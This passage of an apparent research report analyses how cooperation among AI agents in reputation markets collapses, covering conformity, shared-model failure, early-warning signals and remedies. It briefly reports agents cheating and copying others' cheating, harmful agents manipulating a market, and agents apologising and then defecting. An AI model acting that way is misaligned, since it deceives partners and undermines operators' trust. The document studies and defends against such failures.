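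Zhang and colleagues explain the law as the product of the harmful agents' direct influence and the reaction that builds up as other agents respond and prices move. If the combined effect of a given share of harmful agents grows with population size, a smaller share is enough to cause collapse in a larger population. The experiments measured only the combined effect, so they do not show how much each part contributes.

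A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger population. Below the point of collapse, a tenfold increase in population size reduced the severity of the disruption to about an eighth. Growth therefore protects a market against an attacker with a fixed number of agents, but not against one that can easily create new identities to keep its share of the population constant.

Wider reach made the market more fragile. Doubling the average number of ties lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points on average at the two market sizes tested, 300 and 1,000 agents. Making agents follow social information more closely changed it by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Reach matters especially in a reputation system because a registry can show each defection to every agent. If it shows each one to 10,000 agents, defection can spread even if seeing it makes each agent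 only slightly more than 0.01 percentage points more likely to defect.

The scaling law reflects the simulated market more than it reflects language models. Most agents followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a small number. A version without any language models showed a similar pattern, though its exponent was too uncertain to rule out that size had no effect. The collapse threshold also depended heavily on the method of manipulation. Of the three other methods, one caused collapse when under 1% of agents were harmful, another needed 10% to 15%, and the third never caused collapse in the range tested. The 1.5% estimate is therefore a poor guide to a reputation system's safety margin.

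### Minorities that tip a population

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied populations of language models. A typical population was 50 copies of one model, each holding one of two opposing opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the others' current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

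Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The chance that an agent chooses A closely followed

P(A) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference. The formula separates two reasons nearly all agents might support A: they share a bias (h is high), or they are following one another (m is already high and β is large).

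A majority that goes against the model's own preference can last only if β is above 1 and h is small enough, at most about 0.27 when β is 2. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for a small OpenAI model.

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. The next table shows what their equations predict for 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1. With these values, an ordinary agent facing an even split chooses A 60% of the time. The ordinary agents all start out supporting A, and the stubborn ones always support B.

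| Stubborn agents | Ordinary agents supporting A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 0 again | 3% |

Adding a fifteenth stubborn agent tips the population, and removing all 15 does not restore it. In a real group of 50, chance could tip it earlier. The experiments showed the same kind of hysteresis. On one question about gender, adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones changed the majority, and the change lasted after they were removed. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, a stubborn minority of under 10% was enough.

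This may be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that stronger conformity hardly mattered, because conformity also makes agents follow an honest majority. If β rises from 2 to 3 in the example, it takes 22 stubborn agents instead of 15 to tip the population. Once the population has tipped, it takes 12 agents that always support A instead of 6 to bring it back. So stronger conformity may do little to make a collapse more likely while making it harder to reverse.

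What agents see also matters more than the actual number of agents. De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority can appear larger by producing more content. This is a concern for registries like ERC-8004, where a few addresses write many of the ratings, by ASPERN's count.

### When copies of one model make the same choice

AI agents can behave alike without influencing one another. Anthropic reports that when 30 agents on the same model started a software project at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing exercise with no set topic, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program.

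In another experiment, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their earnings. This resembles the collapse an assessor worries about, but the cause is less clear than in the naming example. The agents may have influenced one another, and Anthropic does not describe a comparison with isolated agents. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models.

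*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to choose the same action, which helps when both gain from cooperating and hurts when they need to take different roles. In a market where agents compete for partners, for instance, copies might all approach the same highly rated agent and leave others without work.

### Why adding copies does not spread the risk

A bank reduces its risk by making many small loans instead of a few large ones, because some borrowers repay even when others default. Nagaraj and Lee, at the US Federal Reserve, show that this logic fails when many agents share a model. Their theorem concerns the average harm per agent in the worst cases. As the population grows, accidents that affect single agents average out, but a fault in the shared model still affects every copy.

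Suppose each agent fails on 3% of days. The table shows the average share of agents that fail on the worst 5% of days.

| Number of agents | Agents fail independently | All agents share one model and fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 7% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 60% |

The last column never changes because the model fails on 3 out of every 100 days, and those three days are always among the worst five. Splitting the agents equally among ten models that fail independently would lower the figure to about 17%, again regardless of the number of agents.

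Different models may not fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Counting the companies whose models a population of agents uses can therefore overstate how varied the population is.

Measured similarity between models also depends on how much agreement the analyst expects by chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of excess similarity can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right and are both wrong on 8%. If their mistakes were independent, they should both be wrong on only 4%, so they appear to share a weakness. But if each model gets every question right in an easy half and only 60%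 right in a hard half, independent mistakes within the hard half would produce exactly 8%. An assessor worried about collapse can avoid much of this problem by measuring how often agents fail together on the tasks they will perform, because a situation that is hard for every model is dangerous whether or not the models are unusually alike.

The assessor can use this result in the network's stress test by failing all the agents on one model instead of random groups. In the earlier example with six ties per agent, the population collapsed when about 1% of agents lost their standing at the same time. A model that 30% of agents use would reach that level if one in 30 of its copies failed.

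### When agents both copy and share a weakness

Shared failure can start a collapse that contagion then spreads. In Vaid's teams, one sentence in the instructions led the first agents to cheat, and other agents copied them. Removing that sentence after the first round would have removed the original cause, but the accepted cheating would have stayed in the record.

Similar agents may also be more likely to copy one another. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with wrong answers from other agents. The models went along with a wrong answer more often when it came from their own group, such as agents from the same model family. When the wrong answer came from a different group, they moved away from it. A mistake that begins among copies of one model could therefore spread quickly through the rest while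 having less effect on other agents.

Contagion and shared failure can be separated even when both are present. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared the songs that models favoured independently with those that became popular when the models could see earlier recommendations. Across 13 models, the average correlation between the two was 0.58 when social influence was weak and 0.47 when it was strong. Copying weakened the link between the agents' own tastes and what became popular, but did not remove it. An assessor could likewise compare the partners that agents avoid on their own evidence with those they avoid after seeing others' verdicts.

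Agents that use different models can still fail together. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model but react to one another. If each agent's harmful behaviour rises by a fraction λ of the average among its peers, the population average is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without these reactions. Suppose λ is 0.2 in calm periods and 0.6 under stress. When stress begins, the multiplier doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 for all agents at once, so they fail together. The remedy is to stop agents from relying more on their peers under stress, or to divide them into groups that face separate conditions.

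Nobody has tested whether AI agents become more dependent on their peers under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. This suggests that λ is fairly low in ordinary conditions.

### Adapting the test to reputation

None of these experiments studied cooperation based on reputation. Vaid studied cheating, Zhang and colleagues market manipulation, and De Marzo and colleagues conformity of opinion. Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma and the redemption games described earlier involved cooperation, but apparently no reputations. Reputation could slow contagion, because an agent that copies a defector loses future help. It could also speed contagion, because a judging rule may lead many agents to refuse help after one defection and then mark some of those refusals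 as bad.

Under stern judging, agents ought to refuse to help the planted defector, so the assessor should count only refusals to help agents in good standing as evidence of contagion. The assessor can also track the defector's victims separately from agents that only see its record. If only the victims change their behaviour, they are probably retaliating or have become wary, and hiding the record from other agents would not prevent this.

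The assessor can test a disputed verdict in a similar way. They can replace the opinions used by De Marzo and colleagues with "agent X is trustworthy" and "agent X is not trustworthy", then vary how many other agents appear to hold each view. Fitting the formula to the answers would give β and h for the judgments that matter in the market.

The assessor needs many separate groups as well as many agents. Suppose the share of defectors typically varies between groups by 20 percentage points, even under identical conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points, like the one between Vaid's random and clustered networks, the assessor would then need about 100 groups of each kind.

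## Choosing warning signals and judging their alarms

Under the worked judging rule, most agents still have good reputations when the false-bad error rate is one percentage point below the level that causes a collapse. Ecologists and climate scientists face a similar problem with lakes, fisheries and ice sheets, and have looked for earlier signs of collapse in how a system responds to small disturbances.

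### Critical slowing down

Critical slowing down occurs because the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken as it nears some kinds of tipping point. It also makes fluctuations larger, raising the variance, because new disturbances arrive before old ones have died away. Successive readings become more alike too, which statisticians measure with the lag-1 autocorrelation. This is 0 when each reading is unrelated to the one before and close to 1 when little changes between readings.

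The equation for the worked judging rule shows how large these effects should be. If the good share is a small distance x from its stable level h, that distance changes at the rate

dx/dt = −(1 − μ)h(2h − 1)x.

A disturbance therefore shrinks to about 37% of its original size in

1/[(1 − μ)h(2h − 1)] rounds,

which is the recovery time. At the tipping point h is 0.5, so 2h − 1 is zero and the population no longer recovers at all. If errors strike agents independently, chance makes the good share of N agents fluctuate with a variance of about h(1 − h)/[N(2h − 1)], which also grows without limit as h approaches 0.5.

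The last column of the table shows the recovery time under the equivalent rule for pairs, which has no tipping point.

| False-bad rate μ | Average good share | Recovery time in rounds | Correlation between successive rounds | Typical fluctuation among 10,000 agents | Recovery time in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 1.3 | 0.45 | 24 agents | 1.1 |
| 10% | 87% | 1.7 | 0.56 | 39 agents | 1.3 |
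| 15% | 77% | 2.8 | 0.70 | 57 agents | 1.4 |
| 19% | 62% | 8.0 | 0.88 | 97 agents | 1.6 |

As the error rate rises from 5% to 19%, the average good share falls by a third, while the recovery time grows more than sixfold and the variance sixteenfold. Most of the slowing occurs at the higher error rates in this range. Recovery also slows a little in pairs, where no collapse is near, so a mild slowdown is weak evidence of danger.

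A fall in the number of agents in good standing can be much easier to detect than a rise in the correlation. When the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, about 1,000 of the 10,000 agents lose their good standing. Chance fluctuations are only about 50 agents, so a single reading would reveal the drop. The correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.70, but the assessor would need roughly 450 rounds of records at each error rate to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Critical slowing down is still useful because it helps explain why the average is falling. If the platform has simply caught more cheats, the average can fall while recovery stays quick.

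The records also have to be frequent and complete. If the assessor takes a reading only every ten rounds, the correlation is still just 0.03 at an error rate of 15%, because each disturbance has died away before the next reading. AI agents may complete ten rounds in a minute, so daily statistics could miss the slowdown entirely. Estimating the good share from a sample of 200 agents would add a random error of about 2.4 percentage points, six times the fluctuation the assessor is trying to measure at an error rate of 10%.

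### Results from a lake, beehives and AI communities

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one of the clearest successes of warning signals, an experiment on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

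Results from honeybees were much less encouraging. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives, five of which had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed. Each signal's score was the probability that it would be stronger in a randomly chosen collapsing colony than in a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Variance and autocorrelation scored between 0.32 and 0.53. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 to 0.66, although ten hives are too few for precise estimates.

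Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy colonies. This may be partly because temperature is a poor measure of a colony's strength. The records were also short. In simulations of a colony, a year of data produced no lasting, statistically significant signal, and even frequent readings had to span about 1,600 days to produce one.

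Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions that an assessor of AI agents should also ask: whether the system can undergo the kind of transition that critical slowing down precedes, whether the available records can show the slowing, and whether the signal distinguishes populations that will collapse from those that won't. For a reputation system, the assessor can answer the first question from the equation of the judging rule, and the calculations above help with the second. Answering the third requires evidence from past collapses or realistic simulations.

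The closest thing to a test on AI agents is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated small communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in factories, shared or stole resources, and died if they ran out. In some communities, prompts told half the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence. The researchers then estimated how far each community's stable population was from its tipping point, and how strongly its size on one day correlated with its size on the next.

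| Value that half the agents rejected | Distance from the tipping point, in agents | Correlation from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order matches what critical slowing down predicts. The small differences between the correlations matter because the values are close to 1. If disturbances faded at a steady rate, a correlation of 0.985 would imply a recovery time of about 66 days, and 0.993 about 142 days. However, the researchers compared finished simulations and did not try to predict which communities would collapse. They also measured how many agents survived, and the agents had no formal reputations.

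### Testing a cooperative network with one cheater

An assessor can measure variance and autocorrelation by passive observation, but can also deliberately disturb a population and see how it copes. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, did this in simulations of 100 agents without reputations. Cooperators gave up some of their own payoff to give each neighbour three times that amount, while cheaters gave nothing.

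As in Akçay's model, newcomers copied the strategies of successful agents and some of their ties. At each step, one newcomer replaced a random agent and connected to the agent it copied with 60% probability and to each of that agent's neighbours with probability q. A higher q produces a denser network, which makes cooperators richer but gives a cheater more partners to exploit.

The researchers let a network of cooperators develop for 1,000 steps, introduced one cheater, and waited until either the cheaters or the cooperators had disappeared. They ran 20,000 trials at each value of q, raising it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Cooperation nearly always survived over a wide range of q, then became fragile within a narrow range. They set the threshold at the value of q where a single cheater destroyed cooperation in half of the trials.

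They measured four possible warning signals in each trial.

| Signal | What the researchers measured | Change as collapse approached |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 1 divided by the number of steps needed to eliminate the cheaters | Fell |
| Maximum size | The largest number of cheaters at any time | Rose |
| Average degree | The average number of ties per agent | Rose |
| Structural coefficient | Ties between cooperators divided by ties between cooperators and cheaters | Fell |

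The falling return rate resembles critical slowing down, but the scoring may cause part of the fall. The researchers set the rate to zero whenever the cheaters won, so the rate partly reflects collapses that had already happened.

All four signals gave earlier and more accurate warnings under what biologists call strong selection, when newcomers strongly preferred successful role models. If one agent earned 10 points more than another, newcomers were 2.6 times as likely to copy the higher earner under strong selection, but only 5% more likely under weak selection. Under weak selection, the signals were poor until the readings covered more than about 80% of the way to the threshold.

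Cavaliere and colleagues explain that weak selection gives cheaters less of an advantage, so cooperation survives at much higher values of q. It becomes fragile only shortly before it collapses, so there is little for any signal to detect earlier. Average degree was especially misleading under weak selection, even though it followed q more closely than the other signals did. This is probably because denser networks at first made cooperation slightly safer and only later put it at greater risk.

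Selection is strong in a market of AI agents if operators quickly copy whichever agents earn most. Such a market might give clearer warnings, but it would also collapse at a lower density of ties. The assessor can run the same test in a simulated copy of the market by repeatedly introducing a cheat and recording how long others take to stop helping it. This costs far less than waiting for real cheats, and the trend is useful even if nobody knows the exact threshold.

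### Signals in the pattern of ties

The structural coefficient was generally the most accurate of the four signals under weak selection, which suggests that monitoring the ties between agents can give an earlier warning than counting cooperators. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2018) provides more evidence for this. In its simulated network, agents could change both their strategies and their partners. When they changed partners often enough, cooperation became almost universal, but large outbreaks of defection occasionally interrupted it.

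These outbreaks started from a saddle, a state that is stable against most disturbances but not all. Similarly, a population free of a virus may look stable for years, but a single infected visitor can start an epidemic. Cooperation doesn't recover more slowly from other disturbances before an outbreak, so nobody can predict the outbreak until the disturbance that triggers it has happened. The assessor can only try to recognise the early stage, when the number of defectors is still small but growing by a constant percentage each round.

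Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents start to defect and their number grows by 20% per round. After 13 rounds there are about 100 defectors, or 1% of the population. If that growth continued, half the agents would be defecting about 21 rounds later. An alarm set to trigger at 10% would leave only about nine rounds before half were defecting.

In a related model of epidemics, Kuehn and colleagues found that the number of ties between infected and healthy individuals gave an earlier warning than the number of infected individuals. In the cooperation model, fluctuations in the ties between cooperators and defectors signalled an earlier transition, from steady cooperation to regular swings, but fluctuations in the number of cooperators showed no clear pattern. When the team applied its growth signal to measles records from 60 British cities, the predictions were better than chance but far from reliable.

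In one banking network, the pattern of ties changed years before a crisis. Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, studied loans between Dutch banks in each quarter from 1998 to 2008. They found no sign of the approaching crisis in the number of banks, the number of links or the density of the network. They then compared the number of pairs of banks that lent to each other with the number expected in random networks, and the result depended on which random networks they used.

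Compared with networks that had the same overall density as the real one, the count changed abruptly in 2008, too late to serve as a warning. It showed a gradual drift from early 2005 when the comparison networks also kept each bank's number of lenders and borrowers. Lending loops, in which one bank lent to a second, the second to a third and the third back to the first, were unusually common even earlier, from 2000 to 2004.

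The choice of comparison matters for agents too. Suppose 10,000 agents each give and receive five endorsements at random. About 12 pairs would endorse each other by chance. If 100 of the agents are hubs that each give and receive 104 endorsements, still at random, and the rest give and receive four each, the total number of endorsements is the same, but about 300 pairs would endorse each other by chance. An assessor who ignored the hubs would expect only 12 and might mistake the 300 for collusion.

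Squartini and colleagues could not detect these signals in networks reconstructed from partial data, so the assessor needs data on the actual ties. Their evidence also comes from one crisis in one country, and they looked for the pattern after the event. A network has so many measurable features that some will drift by chance before any given crisis.

*Predicting collapse of adaptive networked systems without knowing the network* (Horstmeyer, Pham and colleagues, 2020) shows that scores alone can sometimes reveal a network's weakness. In the paper's model, each member's growth depends on the sum of its supporters' scores, and the network survives only while it contains at least one closed loop of support. When a single loop remains, every score becomes a whole-number multiple of the smallest positive score. A reputation system that scored agents by adding up their endorsers' scores might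 show the same pattern. But this result requires equally strong ties and a linear scoring rule, and a large market would probably be in trouble long before only one loop remained.

### Letting a computer choose the signal

The assessor could also train a machine-learning system on simulated collapses to find warning signs. Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, simulated networks of 100 agents, again without reputations, in which 10% began as defectors. They ran 20,000 simulations for each setting. Five types of neural network used data on how the numbers of cooperators, defectors and ties of each kind changed to predict which strategy would take over.

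Under strong selection, predictions based on the first 30 to 100 steps were only about 60% accurate. Only one agent could change strategy at each step, so each agent had an average of one chance to change in 100 steps. Accuracy was much higher with 500 or 1,000 steps, but by then many populations may already have moved much of the way toward their final state.

Accuracy was misleadingly high under weak selection because collapses were rare. If only 2% of populations collapse, a system that always predicts recovery is right 98% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that their systems often missed collapses in these conditions, especially when they were given only a few steps. An assessor should therefore judge a system by the share of collapses it catches and the share of its alarms that are right, and ignore its overall accuracy.

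### When no warning comes

A large shock gives no warning because nothing weakens beforehand. In the earlier network with six ties per agent, a faulty update that disabled 120 agents at noon would bring down almost the whole population, but the records from that morning would look normal.

Chance jumps between two stable states, which mainly threaten small populations, are also unpredictable. Variance and autocorrelation may rise just before such a jump, but *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) shows that the same pattern accompanies any large chance fluctuation, even in systems that have only one stable state and cannot tip. The pattern seems predictive only because researchers looking back have selected the cases that ended in a jump.

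Conditions can also change faster than a population can respond. Suppose the false-bad error rate in the worked case rises by one percentage point per round, from 10% to 20%. When it reaches 20%, about 71% of agents still have good reputations, because the population has not had time to settle at the 50% the equation predicts. The average therefore makes the population look much safer than it is, and ten rounds of records are far too few to measure a correlation.

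In some other systems, a fast enough change causes a collapse that a slow change of the same size would not. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) reports that in a simple model of this, variance and autocorrelation rise only some time after the change is fastest. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports that when fast change and random noise combine, there may be no warning sign before the tipping point. The judging rule in the worked example is safe from this kind of collapse. Its stable level is always at least 50% and its tipping point is at most 50%, so a sudden rise in errors can't leave the population below the tipping point unless the new error rate exceeds 20%.

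*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which one system tips another and warning signals appear only in the first. So if many marketplaces rely on one registry, the assessor should monitor the registry as well as the marketplaces.

Signals can also appear when no collapse is coming. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that harmless transitions can produce them, and that random disturbances that are correlated over time can imitate critical slowing down. For example, if inexperienced agents join a market in waves, its average reputation will rise and fall slowly even if each agent recovers quickly. Comparing the market with a similar one, as the lake researchers compared lakes, can help identify such outside causes.

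### How many alarms are right

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 1% of weeks come just before a collapse, and an alarm sounds in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, it sounds in 8 of the 10 dangerous weeks and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7%, come just before a collapse.

| Share of weeks before a collapse | Dangerous weeks caught | False alarms in safe weeks | Share of alarms that are right |
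|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 1% | 64% | 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |

The third row shows the effect of requiring two independent alarms of the original quality to sound together. The share of correct alarms rises from 7% to 39%, but more collapses are missed. Pairing variance with autocorrelation would not achieve this because both respond to the same slowdown and tend to give false alarms together. A better pair might be slower recovery and an independent audit showing more errors in the records.

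Acting whenever any one of many signals gives an alarm leads to more false alarms. If ten independent signals each give a false alarm in 1% of safe weeks, at least one of them will do so in almost 10% of those weeks.

An alarm that is right 7% of the time can still be valuable because it raises the estimated risk of collapse from 1% to 7%. That increase easily justifies an extra audit or a day of closer monitoring. A response that would certainly prevent the collapse is worthwhile if it costs less than about 7% of the damage the collapse would cause. Shutting down a market would rarely pass that test, so a single alarm should normally lead to further checks first.

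### A monitoring plan

The most useful thing to measure may be the cause of the danger itself. If the assessor knows that the judging rule fails at a false-bad error rate of 20%, measuring that rate shows the remaining margin much more directly than critical slowing down does. An audit of about 900 good actions would estimate an error rate of 10% to within two percentage points, if the auditors judge the actions correctly. General signals such as critical slowing down are more useful when the judging rule is unclear or something unexpected is weakening cooperation.

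| What to log | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates in both directions, from an audit | Weekly, and after any change to the judge | The distance to a known tipping point |
| The good share and the rate of helping, for the population and each cluster | Every round | A falling average, larger fluctuations or slower recovery |
| How long wrongly marked agents take to regain good standing | In every case found | Weaker recovery |
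| Ties between cooperators and known defectors | Every round | An outbreak of defection at an early stage |
| Mutual endorsements, compared with random networks that keep each agent's number of ties | Weekly | Slow changes in the structure of the network |
| How many others fall after an agent loses its standing | After every fall | A network that is becoming prone to cascades |

The platform should keep the underlying events as well as the totals, so that the assessor can later compute signals nobody had planned for. It should also record time in both rounds and hours. If agents become twice as fast, a recovery that takes twice as many rounds will take the same number of hours, so a record kept only in hours will not show the slowdown.

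Small test disturbances can reveal a change in the error rate sooner than passive records can. The platform could assign bad reputations to 100 of its own test agents, which look and behave like ordinary ones, and time their recovery. This harms no customer directly and lowers the share of agents in good standing by at most one percentage point in a population of 10,000. In the worked case, a bad agent takes an average of 1/[(1 − μ)h²] rounds to regain its standing, which is 1.5 rounds at an error rate of 10%, 2.0 at 15% and 3.2 at 19%. A few repetitions would be enough to distinguish 10% from 15%, which takes hundreds of rounds with autocorrelation.

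Recovery times for single agents understate the danger near the tipping point because they leave out how bad agents reduce one another's chances of recovery. At an error rate of 19%, a single agent recovers in 3.2 rounds but the population takes 8. A larger test in a simulated copy of the market would show the difference. If 300 of 10,000 agents lost their good standing together, the number in good standing three rounds later would still be about 55 below normal at an error rate of 10%, and about 220 below at 19%.

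Simulations are also the natural place to set alarm thresholds, because a live market will have few or no collapses to learn from. With 100 simulated collapses, the assessor can estimate the share of collapses an alarm detects to within about eight percentage points. The simulations should include sudden shocks and runs as well as slowly rising errors. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* warns that, with a suitable choice of measurements, filters and thresholds, signals can look accurate for past tipping points and still fail for future ones. The assessor should therefore choose thresholds on one set of simulations and test them on another set that uses different models and rules.

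The assessor can then measure the false alarm rate on the live market. If the assessor runs the system silently for six months, an alarm with a 10% weekly false alarm rate should sound two or three times. If it sounds in half the weeks, the simulations lack some ordinary source of variation, such as a weekly cycle in trade.

Publishing the alarms could cause the collapse they are meant to predict. A public alarm would give every agent the same bad news at once, which sets off runs in the lending model of Anand, Gai and Marsili. If one in ten published alarms started a run, the 99 false alarms in the earlier example would cause about ten runs, while the system would warn of only eight real collapses.

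The safer default is to send alarms privately to the people who can check and respond to them. But private alarms can leak, and an operator that receives one early could withdraw its own agents before others know. The assessor can test the effect of publication by showing the alarm to agents in a simulated market and counting how many stop helping partners in good standing. The test should cover several wordings of the alarm. None of the experiments described so far ran this test.

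## Preventing a collapse and recovering from one

Some measures move a population away from its tipping point in advance, others slow a decline that has already begun, and a few can rebuild good reputations after a collapse. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures on AI agents, and the rest come from theory or banking.

| Measure | When it acts | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
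| A way back to good standing | Before | Apologies and messages between pairs of agents |
| Fewer false-bad errors, wider margins | Before | None |
| A variety of models | Before | Models differ in how readily they copy cheating |
| Separated groups | Before | One weak comparison of how cheating spreads |
| Contracts and mediators | Before | Tested in four games |
| Pauses, guarantees and emergency support | During | None |
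| Posted warnings | During | Tested on cheating, not on reputation |
| Restoring reputations | After | None, except a study of how group opinions persist |

### A way back to good standing

Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding the all-bad trap with judging rules that offer a fair second chance, or with outside institutions that restore agents' good reputations after a period of good conduct. A small change to the earlier example rule, letting a bad agent recover with one good partner instead of two, removes the trap at ordinary error rates. It also raises the stable share of good reputations.

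| False-bad rate | Good share if recovery takes two good partners | Good share if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 90% |
| 15% | 77% | 85% |
| 20% | 50% | 79% |
| 30% | 0% | 68% |

An agent has to give something up to take the second chance. In a group with one good member and two bad ones, the bad members contribute to the pool and the good one does not, which acts as a penalty on the bad members.

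The second chance weakens the population's protection against free riders. A formula from Wei and colleagues for small error rates gives the minimum growth the common pool needs for cooperation to resist agents that never contribute. With all error rates at 2%, that minimum is about 1.3% under the worked rule and 4% with the second chance. The difference hardly matters for a task that doubles what agents put in.

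Returning agents also need partners that will cooperate with them again. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model how their last round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. The table shows how often each side cooperated after one agent had defected against a cooperative partner and apologised.

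| Model | Agent that apologised | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Mistral's apologies did not reliably predict cooperation. In one set of 30 trials, only one of the two Mistral agents had defected, but both apologised every time and then both defected. In a second experiment, agents could take over part of their victim's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after defecting, but not when Claude and Mistral did. The agents chose whether to apologise or compensate their victims, so these results do not show that either action caused cooperation. They do suggest that a platform should restore reputations based on later conduct and ignore apologies.

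Messages may still help honest agents recover from accidents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one type of agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time when agents could write to each other, compared with 9% when they could not. Messages allowed its partners to attribute an occasional defection to noise. Another type almost always defected, with or without messages.

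### Fewer errors and wider margins

Reducing false-bad errors moves a population directly away from the tipping point. If the error rate is 15%, a second check that removes a third of the wrongful bad marks lowers it to 10%. The second check should use a different model from the first. However, adding this check delays the exposure of real cheats.

Operators should also fix the failures that stop agents from doing what they intended. When errors are rare, Wei and colleagues' successful rules achieve about 1 − 3f − 2μ of the possible gains from cooperation, where f is the rate of failed contributions. Preventing one failure is therefore worth more than preventing one false-bad error. When a contribution fails, the group goes without it that round, and the agent's reputation usually suffers as well.

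A lower error rate also lets the population recover from a larger shock. If a brief fault gives every agent on one model a bad reputation, the population recovers under the worked rule only if the share of agents that still have good reputations is above the tipping point. This limits how many agents can safely use the same model.

| False-bad rate | Largest share of agents that can lose their standing together |
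|---|---|
| 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 70% |
| 19% | 40% |

These limits ignore endorsements. With endorsements, the limit was only about 1% in the earlier network with six ties per agent, so the assessor should calculate the limit both with and without them and use the lower one. Wider score margins raise the limit with endorsements, but they also protect dishonest agents.

### A variety of models and separated groups

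Nagaraj and Lee argue that if the harm is irreversible and no check can catch the action in time, only reducing dependence on the shared model beforehand lowers the risk of a shared fault, and that monitoring and emergency stops cannot remove it. Their argument applies to an agent that sends a large payment, but less to one that refuses to help, because that agent can help next time.

They also find that individual operators invest too little in prevention because other operators bear part of the harm. A platform may therefore have to cap the share of agents that run on any one model. The cap would force some operators to use a weaker or more expensive model, and it protects the market only if the permitted models fail at different times.

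Dividing a market into groups limits how far trouble can spread, but agents can harm one another by persuasion as well as through their work. Nagaraj and Lee show that separating the technical connections does not contain an outbreak if persuasion alone can spread it. The groups would also need separate message channels. The drawback of dividing a market is lost trade. Splitting 10,000 agents into ten equal groups, for example, removes about 90% of each agent's possible partners.

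### Contracts and mediators

A platform can also make cooperation depend less on reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner gets nothing. If both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector gives its partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each agent then earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

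A mediator acts for the agents that delegate their decision to it. It could cooperate if both agents delegate, and defect if only one does. An agent that delegates then gets a payoff of 2 if its partner also delegates, and is protected from exploitation if its partner doesn't.

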